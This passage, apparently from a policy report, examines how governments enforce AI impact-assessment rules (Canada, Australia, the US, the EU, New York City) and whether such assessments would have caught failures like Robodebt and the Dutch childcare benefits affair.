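| UK transparency standard | Mandatory policy for central government | In phases from March 2024 | The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | No legal penalty; criticism in Parliament |
| UK ethics framework | Guidance | None | The project team | None |

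### Canada and Australia

Canada has the widest range of responses. The 2023 version of its directive allowed any measure permitted by the Financial Administration Act and referred departments to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Framework for the Management of Compliance* (2010). Under that framework, the mildest responses are talking to the department or coaching the employee responsible. If that fails, the Treasury Board can attach conditions to a department's funding, and the employee can lose performance pay or face suspension. In the most serious cases, the Treasury Board can freeze funds or put an institution in "receivership", and the employee can lose their job.

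The head of the department normally chooses the first response, after considering the harm, any earlier breaches and whether this one was deliberate. Treasury Board officials then judge whether that response was adequate. They can require an audit or refer the matter to the Auditor General. Severe measures seem out of proportion to a late questionnaire, so most breaches would probably be handled through discussion.

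Enforcement also depends on someone noticing the breach. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that a senior official approve a summary of how each system meets the directive and send it to the Secretariat before launch. The Secretariat would publish an annual overview. One goal was to "increase and verify" compliance, which suggests that the Secretariat had no routine way to confirm compliance during the directive's first five years.

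The same officials proposed deleting the directive's section on consequences because the policy it falls under already covered them. The deletion might make the consequences harder for a project team to look up, but they would still apply, since the compliance framework covers all Treasury Board policy rules. The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025, partly to make senior officials more accountable, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The Button Newsletter, published by a consultancy, gives 24 June 2026 as the date by which existing systems had to comply.

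Australia's revised policy on government use of AI took effect on 15 December 2025. It binds most federal departments and agencies, but not the defence portfolio or the intelligence agencies. Government corporations can choose whether to follow it. DTA (2026) set 15 June 2026 for the first of the new requirements and December 2026 for the rest.

An agency that decides to deploy a high-risk use must report it to the Digital Transformation Agency and review it at least once a year. The assessment rules set no penalty for missing a deadline or leaving a use off the register. Each agency keeps its register internally, so an outsider is unlikely to spot an omission. But the policy requires agencies to give staff and the public a way to report AI safety concerns, and a complaint might reveal a missing assessment.

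### The American deadline of 3 April 2026

The clearest test of a deadline so far was in the United States, where the memorandum gave agencies 365 days to document that their high-impact AI met the minimum practices. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects. Agencies had to get a waiver for any system that did not comply, or safely stop using it.

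An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system on the grounds that following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer can't delegate the decision, and must explain it in writing and report it to the Office of Management and Budget within 30 days. The officer must also certify each year that the waiver is still valid, and the agency must publish a summary of the waiver and the reasons for it.

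This test uses the same two grounds as the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum, in almost the same words, although *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) calls it broader and more permissive. Despite the similar wording, chief AI officers may feel freer to grant waivers under a policy that puts more emphasis on speed.

Agencies had other ways to avoid the minimum practices. They could decide that a system was not high-impact after all, take it out of service for more development, or run it as a limited pilot. If an agency decides that a system is not high-impact, the memorandum requires it to publish a summary of that decision only if the system's purpose is on the list of uses presumed to be high-impact.

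#### What the agencies did

For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies about their progress and checked the inventories of AI uses that agencies had published by then. The article covers 15 agencies by name.

| Agency | What it reported or changed | What remained unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Completed nine compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses; returned four uses to pre-deployment or retired them | Whether the entries are accurate |
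| Labor | Listed one high-impact use; paused or ended any use that fell short | Nothing, by its own account |
| NASA | Removed uses that fell short; kept one high-impact use | Its independent review and monitoring protocols |
| State | Retired one high-impact use that had been a pilot | No information on appeals for its other two |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified a records system as not high-impact | Its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet every requirement |
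| Energy | Reclassified two Microsoft Copilot products as not high-impact | Did not respond to FedScoop |
| General Services Administration | Published an inventory; reported ending no uses for non-compliance | The inventory gives no risk levels |
| National Science Foundation, Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Small Business Administration | Identified no high-impact uses | Whether an outsider would agree |
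| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | Published no updated inventory and did not respond | Whether they complied at all |

The best evidence that the deadline had an effect is that Veterans Affairs withdrew four systems it had already deployed. Some went back to pre-deployment, so they may return. The department's 90 remaining uses include tools that help staff review colonoscopies and breast exams. Its completed fields show that someone answered the questions, but an outsider would have to examine the systems to know whether the answers were right. At NASA, a spokesperson said that the agency's one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but the inventory recorded that nobody had finished the independent review.

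The Energy Department's two reclassified products were Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365 at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The change seems to have left the department with no deployed high-impact uses. It may have been correct, since staff can use a general office assistant without basing any significant decision on it. The same could be true of the Environmental Protection Agency's records system. But both agencies made these changes around the time of a deadline that would have required more work on the systems, and readers of an inventory need a reason for such a change to tell whether the agency was correcting a mistake or avoiding that work.

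The waiver at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which also belongs to the Energy Department, covers a tool that searches documents for lessons from past work and excuses it from independent review. The department lists the tool as not high-impact, and if that label is right, the tool didn't need a waiver. Most agencies' inventories don't mention waivers, and Langevin found that Homeland Security and the General Services Administration did not disclose in their compliance plans whether they had any.

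Homeland Security's silence matters more than most agencies' because its high-impact AI uses include Mobile Fortify, an app that agents use to photograph people and check their identity against a database of biometric records. A partial government shutdown had limited the department's operations for more than 50 days. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution did not accept this as an excuse, since officials had known the deadline for a year. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology noted that agencies had been working on similar requirements since March 2024.

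Some agencies may have lacked the staff to comply. Langevin notes that some chief AI officers have technical experts working for them, while others do the job alongside unrelated duties. The small agency that supervises offenders in Washington, D.C., was still writing its procedure for waivers. The problem predates this memorandum. Langevin cites a 2023 study that could verify fewer than 40% of the actions required by earlier federal AI rules.

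FedScoop's account mentions no case in which the Office of Management and Budget ordered an agency to stop using a system. The memorandum lets the Office request documents and hold periodic reviews, but the agency itself is responsible for stopping, even if it has missed the deadline and has not reported it.

#### What federal auditors have found

In 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, published reports on parts of the problem, but they do not show whether each agency met the April deadline.

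In February, GAO found that Homeland Security's January AI inventory contained the required information. However, the entries give little detail about how well immigration enforcement tools perform, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). An agency can therefore pass an audit of its inventory without telling the public much about whether its tools work.

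GAO's 7 October report, *IT Dashboard: Selected Agencies' Investment Ratings Fail to Fully Consider Risks*, is about technology spending in general, but it gives a reason to doubt the ratings that agencies assign to their own projects, including the label "not high-impact".

A week later, the Government Accountability Office's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) looked at the Defense Department, which had reported 378 AI uses by February and doesn't have to list them individually in an inventory. The auditors found problems with staffing and with cooperation between offices. Because GAO can't compel an agency to follow its advice, they recommended that Congress consider directing the department to carry out their earlier recommendations on AI.

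Agencies can also obstruct an audit. GAO spent 18 months examining how six agencies protected data from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team. *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE's data practices* (Bracken, 2026) reports that four agencies gave incomplete information and that the Small Business Administration and Veterans Affairs did not engage. *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that two agencies challenged GAO's authority to investigate and that the auditors could not establish whether staff had followed security rules. That audit was not about AI, but Veterans Affairs also has the longest list of high-impact systems in FedScoop's account, with 90 entries. If the department treated an AI audit the same way, nobody outside it could confirm those entries.

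### Supervision and fines in Europe

The EU's AI Act gives enforcement to authorities outside the body that uses the system. Each country had to designate at least one market surveillance authority by 2 August 2025. These authorities can demand documents, order a provider or deployer to correct a problem, and have a system withdrawn. Anyone who believes a body has broken the Act can complain to them. Many countries were late. In summer 2026, FPF found that only a limited number, including Ireland and Italy, had told the European Commission which authority would be their main contact.

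The Act's penalty provisions have applied since August 2025, so an authority can already act against a public body that uses a banned practice, such as social scoring. It can't yet penalise one for failing to carry out a fundamental rights assessment, because that duty doesn't apply until December 2027.

Article 99 of the Act sets three levels of maximum fines: €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover for a banned practice, €15 million or 3% for breaches of most duties on providers and deployers, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving an authority false or misleading information. For large companies the higher figure applies, but a ministry has no turnover, so the fixed sum would be its limit.

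These maximums may never apply to a ministry, because each member state decides how far its public bodies can be fined. A welfare agency in one country could therefore face a large fine for conduct that would bring no fine in a neighbouring country. The 2024 text also leaves Article 27, which requires the rights assessment, off the list of duties covered by the second level of fines, so countries have to set their own penalty for skipping an assessment.

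Data protection law also lets member states decide whether to fine public authorities. Germany generally exempts them, but the Netherlands does not. In 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory processing of data on the nationality of childcare benefit applicants.

A fine on a public body moves money from one public account to another, and the official who made the decision doesn't pay it. It may also leave the body with less to spend on the people it harmed. The fine has some value because it puts an independent finding on the record and a minister has to answer for it. For a claimant whose payments have stopped, an order to switch off the system would usually be more useful.

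### Courts, ombudsmen and control of the money

A court can overturn an agency's decision, but it normally considers whether the decision was lawful, not whether the agency completed its AI assessment. In *Haghshenas v Canada* (2023), an applicant challenged a work permit refusal partly because the immigration department had used Chinook, its tool for condensing files. The Federal Court accepted that AI had helped assemble the material but found that an officer had made the decision. The court had to determine whether the decision was reasonable, "whether or not artificial intelligence was used", and it dismissed the case.

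The court didn't decide the case on the basis of Canada's directive. By the same reasoning, a department could win without a required assessment if the court accepted the officer's reasons, or lose despite a perfect one. The claimants who successfully challenged SyRI and the South Wales police's use of face recognition relied on general law, such as the right to private life. They won changes that affected everyone, but both cases took years and had organisations or lawyers willing to pursue them. Lancos (2026), in *Digitalisation of Public Administration in Europe*, lists limited access to effective remedies among the main problems with automated decisions, and considers EU law's protection fragmented.

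An ombudsman investigates complaints about public bodies at no charge to the complainant and can look at unfair treatment that isn't illegal. But ombudsmen usually make recommendations rather than orders. In 2017 the Dutch National Ombudsman found that the tax administration had treated 232 families too harshly over childcare benefits and recommended compensation. Most affected parents received compensation only after the affair became a national scandal.

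Budget approval can be more effective because it comes before launch, when a finance ministry can refuse to release money until it sees the assessment. New South Wales links its AI assessment to the review of large digital projects. Budget approval doesn't help with tools that need no new money, such as an AI feature that a supplier adds to existing software or the analytics platform that New Orleans police received for free.

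An agency can also write its requirements into a contract and end the contract if the vendor breaks them. The General Services Administration, which handles much of the US government's purchasing, issued a standard clause for AI contracts in autumn 2026. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) reports that some people who had commented on earlier drafts were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice. Such a clause gives an agency power over its supplier, though an agency that depends on the software may be reluctant to end the contract. The clause does nothing about an agency that ignores its own duties.

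### New York City's hiring-audit law

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, has penalties but lets employers decide whether it covers them. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor test the tool every year for bias by race and sex, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

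In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for these documents from 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, each from under 5% of employers. The researchers could not tell how many of the others had broken the law, because an employer doesn't have to publish anything if its tool is out of scope. Under the city's rules, a tool is covered only if its output is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor, or overrides other conclusions. An employer whose recruiters consider a score along with an interview can decide that the law doesn't apply and doesn't have to tell anyone.

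Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, meaning the tool selected people from the less successful group at least 80% as often as people from the most successful one. As a rule of thumb, American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination. The tools may have been that fair, but employers with worse results had a reason to stop using the tool or to decide that it was out of scope.

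City officials did little to test these decisions. In December 2025, auditors for the New York State Comptroller reported that the department in charge had received only two complaints in about two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found 17 potential cases among the same companies.

An American agency can avoid the minimum practices by deciding that a score isn't "a principal basis" for its decision, just as a private employer can avoid the rules on hiring software by deciding that a recruiter's judgement counts for more than the software. Unlike private employers, agencies answer to ministers and legislators and don't lose customers when they publish bad results.

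### Do penalties help?

The argument for penalties is that agencies have deadlines to meet, budgets to keep to and ministers to satisfy, so they will put a duty last if neglecting it has no consequences. Five US departments could apparently miss the April deadline for publishing an update. In Britain, public bodies hardly used the transparency standard until the government made it compulsory for central departments.

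Opponents reply that severe penalties discourage honesty. An official who expects punishment for an incomplete assessment has a reason to call the system low-risk, describe it as a pilot or leave it off the register. If the official leaves it off, the government loses both the assessment and the knowledge that the system exists.

Both sides have a point, and which effect is stronger depends on whether anyone checks the classification. Suppose an agency needs 400 hours of staff time to comply with the rules for a high-impact system, and 10 hours to write a note saying the system isn't high-impact. If the agency is caught misclassifying the system, the penalty is equivalent to 1,000 hours of staff time.

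| Chance of getting caught | Penalty if caught | Average cost of wrongly classifying the system |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,000 hours | 30 hours |
| 2% | 10,000 hours | 210 hours |
| 50% | 1,000 hours | 510 hours |

Evasion is still cheaper than compliance when the penalty is ten times larger, but not when half of the classifications are checked. Officials also care about the public and their own reputations, so they won't all choose the cheaper option. But the calculation explains why New York's fines could achieve so little, and why a government should spend money on checking classifications before it increases penalties.

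Such checks can rely on a sample. Suppose an agency labels 300 uses low-risk, and 30 of the labels are wrong. An outside reviewer who examines 30 uses at random has about a 96% chance of finding at least one mistake. At two hours each, the review takes 60 hours. If the reviewer found a mistake, they could look at more of the agency's systems, and the agency would have to publish its reasons for any label it wanted to keep.

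This review would miss systems that the agency never listed, so governments also need to give agencies a reason to report them. They could do this by adopting Canada's distinction between honest mistakes and deliberate breaches. An agency that reports its own missed assessment could get a few months to complete it, with the system suspended if it can stop people's payments or endanger them. The severe measures would apply only to agencies that hide a system or knowingly misdescribe it.

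## Whether assessment catches harmful systems

Spot checks and penalties can make agencies complete their assessments, but the effort is worthwhile only if assessment reduces the harm that systems do. Many governments now act on the assumption that it does, but few researchers have tested this.

### What a good test would need

To learn whether assessment catches harmful systems, a researcher would have to follow assessed systems after launch, count harms such as wrongly stopped payments, and compare them with similar systems that nobody had assessed. The systems would have to be similar because agencies assess their riskiest systems most thoroughly. Comparing assessed systems with all the others could therefore make assessment look harmful even if it prevented harm.

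The British *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2025) defines impact evaluation as establishing whether, how far, how and why an intervention had its intended effects. The guidance is about AI itself, but a government could evaluate its assessments of AI systems in the same way.

A test of whether assessment reduces harm would need many systems. Suppose 10% of unassessed systems cause serious harm and assessment halves that to 5%. A researcher would need about 435 systems in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, far more than the 22 assessments Canada had published by August 2024. A study with fewer systems could count errors per claim, since one system may handle thousands of claims. For example, a government with 300 older systems, too many for most governments to assess at once, could assess a random 150 first, then compare error rates in the two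 halves before assessing the rest.

No study of a government framework seems to include both a comparison group and data on outcomes after launch. The New South Wales validation compared risk ratings with the ratings its testers expected, and the Carnegie Mellon researchers only proposed following projects for years. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026), a paper on AI assessment in the Global South, argues that "impact data does not even exist".

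The closest thing to a controlled test is the follow-up to Gender Shades, an outside audit that found commercial face-analysis software least accurate for darker-skinned women. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2021) describes how two researchers compared the audited products with others a year later and found the audited ones significantly less biased. This suggests that public criticism can improve a product. But the products were not chosen at random, and the researchers measured software errors, not harm to people. An agency that files its own assessment without publicity also faces much less pressure than those companies did.

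### Experiments on assessment forms

In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, Johnson and Heidari (2023) studied how forms affect the people who fill them in. They ran an 80-minute online exercise with 38 students on an AI ethics course. In teams of three or four, students played a machine learning scientist, a product manager and one or two user representatives at a company with a lifelike video chatbot. Half the teams assessed a version that interviewed job candidates, and the others assessed one that users could adapt to any purpose. Each team worked on one of three forms: Canada's questionnaire, one from the US federal Chief Information Officers Council, or Microsoft's.

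| Average rating out of 5 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Excitement about generative AI | 4.11 | 3.94 |
| Concern about generative AI | 4.00 | 4.32 |
| Machine learning experts' responsibility for dealing with the problems | 4.24 | 4.50 |

Nineteen students changed their concern rating, and 15 of them became more concerned. If each had been equally likely to move either way, 15 or more would have become more concerned only about 1% of the time. But that figure assumes the students changed their ratings independently, and teammates influence each other. Johnson and Heidari ran no significance tests. They also had no group that discussed the chatbot without a form, so the discussion alone might have worried students just as much.

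The differences between forms are more informative, because each group serves as a comparison for the others. Five students listed stereotyping as a top concern after using Microsoft's form, which mentions it, and no one who used another form did. Several students became concerned about children after using the American form, the only one that asks about them. Questions on a form can therefore make people notice a harm, and a team may overlook a harm that its form leaves out.

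Several students who used Canada's form could not understand its scores, and one wanted to see which other answers would have led to a lower score. That would help a team improve its design, but it would also help a team lower its score by changing only its answers. Another student pointed out that a team could report having a procedure for a problem without the procedure having to meet any standard. Students using each of the three forms thought parts of it did not suit a general-purpose chatbot. Many also lacked the information they needed to answer, as real teams often do early in a project.

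In *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) tested whether AI can help with this brainstorming. They designed an AI assistant in five workshops with 28 people and tested it in ten more with 54 people. In the tests, teams worked with or without the assistant to list benefits, risks and safeguards for a chatbot companion or a system for allocating donor kidneys. Raters with backgrounds in law or AI engineering then scored each idea.

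| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot: risks listed | 96 | 80 |
| Chatbot: plausibility of risks, out of 5 | 3.86 | 3.56 |
| Kidney system: risks listed | 46 | 42 |
| Kidney system: plausibility of risks, out of 5 | 3.70 | 3.65 |

The AI assistant clearly improved the chatbot assessments. For the kidney system, the difference in plausibility could easily be due to chance, although raters considered the AI-assisted teams' safeguards slightly more effective. The kidney result matters more to public bodies because they often assess specialised systems. People tended to think of long-term effects on society, while the assistant mostly suggested faults in the model. There were only ten test workshops, so one unusually productive team could have affected the results.

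People who assessed the chatbot with AI were less anxious about it afterwards, and more willing to recommend it, than those who worked without AI. Students in the classroom became more concerned. Neither change shows whether a product is safe, because a team may feel reassured after finding good safeguards or just after writing a lot of notes.

Relying on volunteers may also make the forms look more effective than they are. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) notes that people who already care about responsible AI are more likely to join such trials. Trials of forms also tend to be small. In *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template with AI Practitioners*, by Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2024), eight practitioners and five compliance experts evaluated a completed report. A mandatory form has to work even for officials who consider it a waste of time, and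 none of these experiments deliberately recruited such officials.

### The Australian federal pilot

The Australian trial of late 2024 is more realistic because officials assessed their own agencies' projects. In 23 survey responses on the draft tool, 65% said it helped them find risks that existing processes would have missed. More usefully, 41% said the assessment led to changes in the project, according to the Digital Transformation Agency.

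That is about nine responses for 43 assessments, so as few as a fifth of the projects may have changed. The agency doesn't describe the changes, so it is hard to tell how much they mattered, as with those that the New South Wales review committee required. The agency studied how officials completed the assessments, not what they wrote, and most projects were at too early a stage to have harmed or helped anyone.

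The pilot gives better evidence about how much work an assessment takes than about whether it catches harmful systems. In nearly 90% of responses, officials completed the form within five working days, but one assessment involved more than 20 people and took more than 20 working days.

During the three-month pilot, fourteen uses of AI went beyond the opening stage of the assessment, but no team completed every step and none got through the legal review. The Digital Transformation Agency reports that agencies' lawyers usually needed at least several weeks and wanted a clearer account of what they were approving. The pilot therefore produced no evidence on whether legal review would stop an unlawful project, which is what Australia had most needed it to do a few years earlier.

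### Two failures in hindsight

An assessor can also apply today's frameworks to systems that failed before the frameworks existed. This test favours the frameworks because the assessor already knows where to look. It is better at showing that a framework would have missed a system than at showing that officials would have caught it. It also can't show how many harmless systems the same rules would have delayed.

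#### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian scheme for recovering overpaid welfare benefits, some paid as far back as 2010–11. The Department of Human Services took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it evenly across 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported. But benefits depended on what people earned in each fortnight.

Suppose a woman earns 26,000 Australian dollars in the first half of the year, loses her job, and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights. Averaging her income over the year gives 1,000 dollars a fortnight, even for the fortnights in which she earned nothing. If the rules cut her benefit by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above 100 dollars a fortnight, the software calculates an overpayment of 450 dollars a fortnight, or 5,850 dollars in total. She owes nothing, but may have to find payslips from years ago to prove it.

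*Accountability and justice*, a paper calling for a royal commission, estimates that the government raised $1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost $752 million, often through private debt collectors. The Royal Commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

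The Royal Commission found that government lawyers had warned officials in 2014 that averaging did not comply with social security law, but the proposal that went to ministers did not disclose this. In 2018 an outside law firm reached a similar view in draft advice, but officials did not act on it or have it finalised. When tribunals repeatedly rejected averaging in individual cases, the department didn't appeal, so no higher court had to rule on the method.

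The government announced in November 2019 that it would stop raising debts based only on averaged income. In 2020 it settled a class action and cancelled the debts based on averaging, according to the catalogue entry for the report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a joint statement with other ministers, Albanese quoted the commission's verdict that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

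#### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax administration paid childcare benefits in advance and checked later whether parents were entitled to them. A risk model trained on past cases scored applications, and officials examined those with the highest scores. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen.

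For years, the authorities applied an all-or-nothing rule. A parent who had made a small mistake, such as failing to document part of the cost, could have to repay the whole year's benefit. The affair affected tens of thousands of parents, and some had to repay tens of thousands of euros. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned the next month.

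The model helped choose whom officials examined, but it did not set the penalty. Some families also came under suspicion because the tax administration was investigating their childcare agency. Assessing the model alone would therefore have addressed only part of the harm.

#### Whether today's rules would cover them

| Framework | Robodebt | Dutch risk model |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Open: a department could call averaging a simple calculation | In |
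| Australia (federal) | Probably out: a fixed formula, not AI | In |
| United States | Out: people wrote all the rules | Presumed in |
| New South Wales | Probably out, as predefined logic | Register; assessment open |
| Western Australia | In | In |
| United Kingdom | Probably needs a public record | Needs a public record |
| European Union | Out: people wrote all the rules | In, with high-risk duties from December 2027 |

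Most of these frameworks could miss Robodebt, the usual Australian example of why they are needed. New South Wales's exclusion is surprising because the state's first framework came weeks after its ombudsman revealed that Revenue NSW had unlawfully automated debt recovery (iTnews, *NSW gov AI projects to face new risk regime*).

Australia may fill the gap with its planned legal framework for automated decisions. The Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision making by government* counts 46 instances of legislation that authorises such decisions, some with detailed safeguards and some with none. The independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a bill on 7 September 2026 that would require agencies to assess the risks of significant automated actions, whether or not they use AI, according to OPAX's tracking page, *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026).

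#### What an assessor could have found

Robodebt would fail on legal authority, and the 2014 legal advice was enough to show this. It would also fail on reliability. An assessor could have taken 500 old cases with complete payslips, calculated each debt from both averaged and actual earnings, and counted how often the results differed. The test needs no knowledge of AI and would probably have taken a few weeks. But an assessor could have used the legal advice only if officials had provided it, and officials who left it out of a proposal to ministers might also have left it out of an assessment form.

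The Dutch model would fail on fairness and equal treatment. Its inputs included citizenship, which an assessor would have seen by reading the list, before running any tests. The assessor would then compare how often the model flagged innocent citizens and innocent non-citizens. Removing that input might not have been enough, since Amsterdam left nationality out of its welfare model and still found bias.

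An assessor would have found it harder to challenge the repayment rule. A rights assessment includes asking what happens to someone whom officials wrongly suspect, and the answer should have caused alarm. However, the highest administrative court for these cases accepted the rule until October 2019, so an assessor who checked only whether the process was lawful could have approved it. An assessor who judged proportionality independently might have objected, but would have been disagreeing with the court.

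#### Who could have stopped them

The people best placed to stop Robodebt were the ministers and senior officials who wanted the savings. Tribunals could cancel individual debts but not end the scheme. Australia's current federal review committee can only advise, and it might never review a system that doesn't use AI. The Royal Commission recommended a body "with the power to monitor and audit" automated decisions, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. Unless legislators also let that body suspend systems, it would depend on ministers to act on its findings.

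The Dutch data protection authority had power over the risk model, but it did not issue its fine until 2021, after the damage was done. From December 2027, the authorities that supervise the EU's AI Act will be able to act when a public body skips its rights assessment for a new high-risk system.

A current Australian case shows how hard it can be to judge a repaired system from outside. The employment department planned to resume some of its most severe automated welfare penalties in late October 2026, more than two years after it began suspending them because of IT errors and failures to implement social security policy. *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) reports that the department promised IT changes and better training, but advocates objected that the government had not shown how it had dealt with the unfair and unlawful decisions. A published test on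 past cases could have answered at least part of that objection.

### Whether assessment is only paperwork

Critics argue that assessment can become paperwork that makes a decision look careful after officials have already made it. The argument has four premises:

1. A form covers only the harms that its designers thought of and could put into categories.
2. The organisation that wants the system supplies the answers.
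3. That organisation also decides whether the answers are good enough.
4. A completed form makes people more willing to accept the system.

Metcalf and colleagues argue that forms miss harms. They distinguish harms, which people experience, from impacts, the measurements that stand in for them. An environmental assessor, for example, measures pollution in a river, not the illness of someone who drinks from it. Canada's visa assessment, which rated the effect on rights as little or none, has the same problem. Das and colleagues note that only nine of the 65 risk questions call for a written explanation. Meanwhile, one applicant reported that the official processing time had risen from about 210 days to more than 390. The classroom study suggests that better questions can reduce this problem, but no form can cover everything.

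The organisation's control over the answers is hard to avoid. Selbst (2021), in *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, argues that technology firms have information that regulators lack, so the firms will always have some discretion over an assessment and regulators will need their cooperation. The same applies to a government agency, especially one that depends on a vendor. But outsiders can still check some claims. For example, they could see without the department's cooperation that dividing annual income by 26 gives the wrong answer for seasonal workers.

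Some frameworks let the organisation judge its own answers, while others do not. Metcalf and colleagues argue that accountability requires an outside body that can demand changes, because without one, organisations gradually decide for themselves what compliance means. This criticism applies to most federal assessments in Australia and the United States, since the agency approves its own work. It is weaker where an outside body can refuse a certificate or a court can review the result.

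There is much less evidence that a completed form makes people accept a bad system. Officials ran Robodebt for years without this kind of assessment, so they evidently didn't need one to justify it. The participants who felt reassured in the chatbot workshops fit the critics' theory, but their reassurance may have been warranted. A direct test would show people the same flawed system with or without a completed assessment and compare approval rates.

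Defenders reply that forms create records and duties that others can use later. Selbst accepts much of this, and says assessments are meant to make developers consider harms early and document their decisions and reasons. Firms can easily avoid considering harms early in any serious way, but even imperfect documents can help regulators learn what to require. Metcalf and colleagues also note that parties to a lawsuit could obtain the assessments made under a proposed American law for companies.

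The duty to write an assessment has given courts and auditors something definite to check. In the South Wales face recognition case, the Court of Appeal held that the police force's data protection assessment was deficient, partly because the force had wrongly assumed that it was not infringing the right to private life. Dutch auditors could criticise the police over iTrechter partly because a legally required assessment did not exist.

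Records usually help only after people have been harmed. Australia's Royal Commission could reconstruct what officials knew about Robodebt because many documents survived, but it reported in July 2023, more than three years after the government abandoned income averaging. Officials who expect others to read a record may also avoid creating one, for instance by leaving legal advice in draft. A government can make that harder by barring a system from operating until someone has completed and signed the assessment. If Australia had required a signed statement of legal authority before the first Robodebt notice, officials would have had to change the law, drop the scheme or sign a claim that their own lawyers had contradicted.
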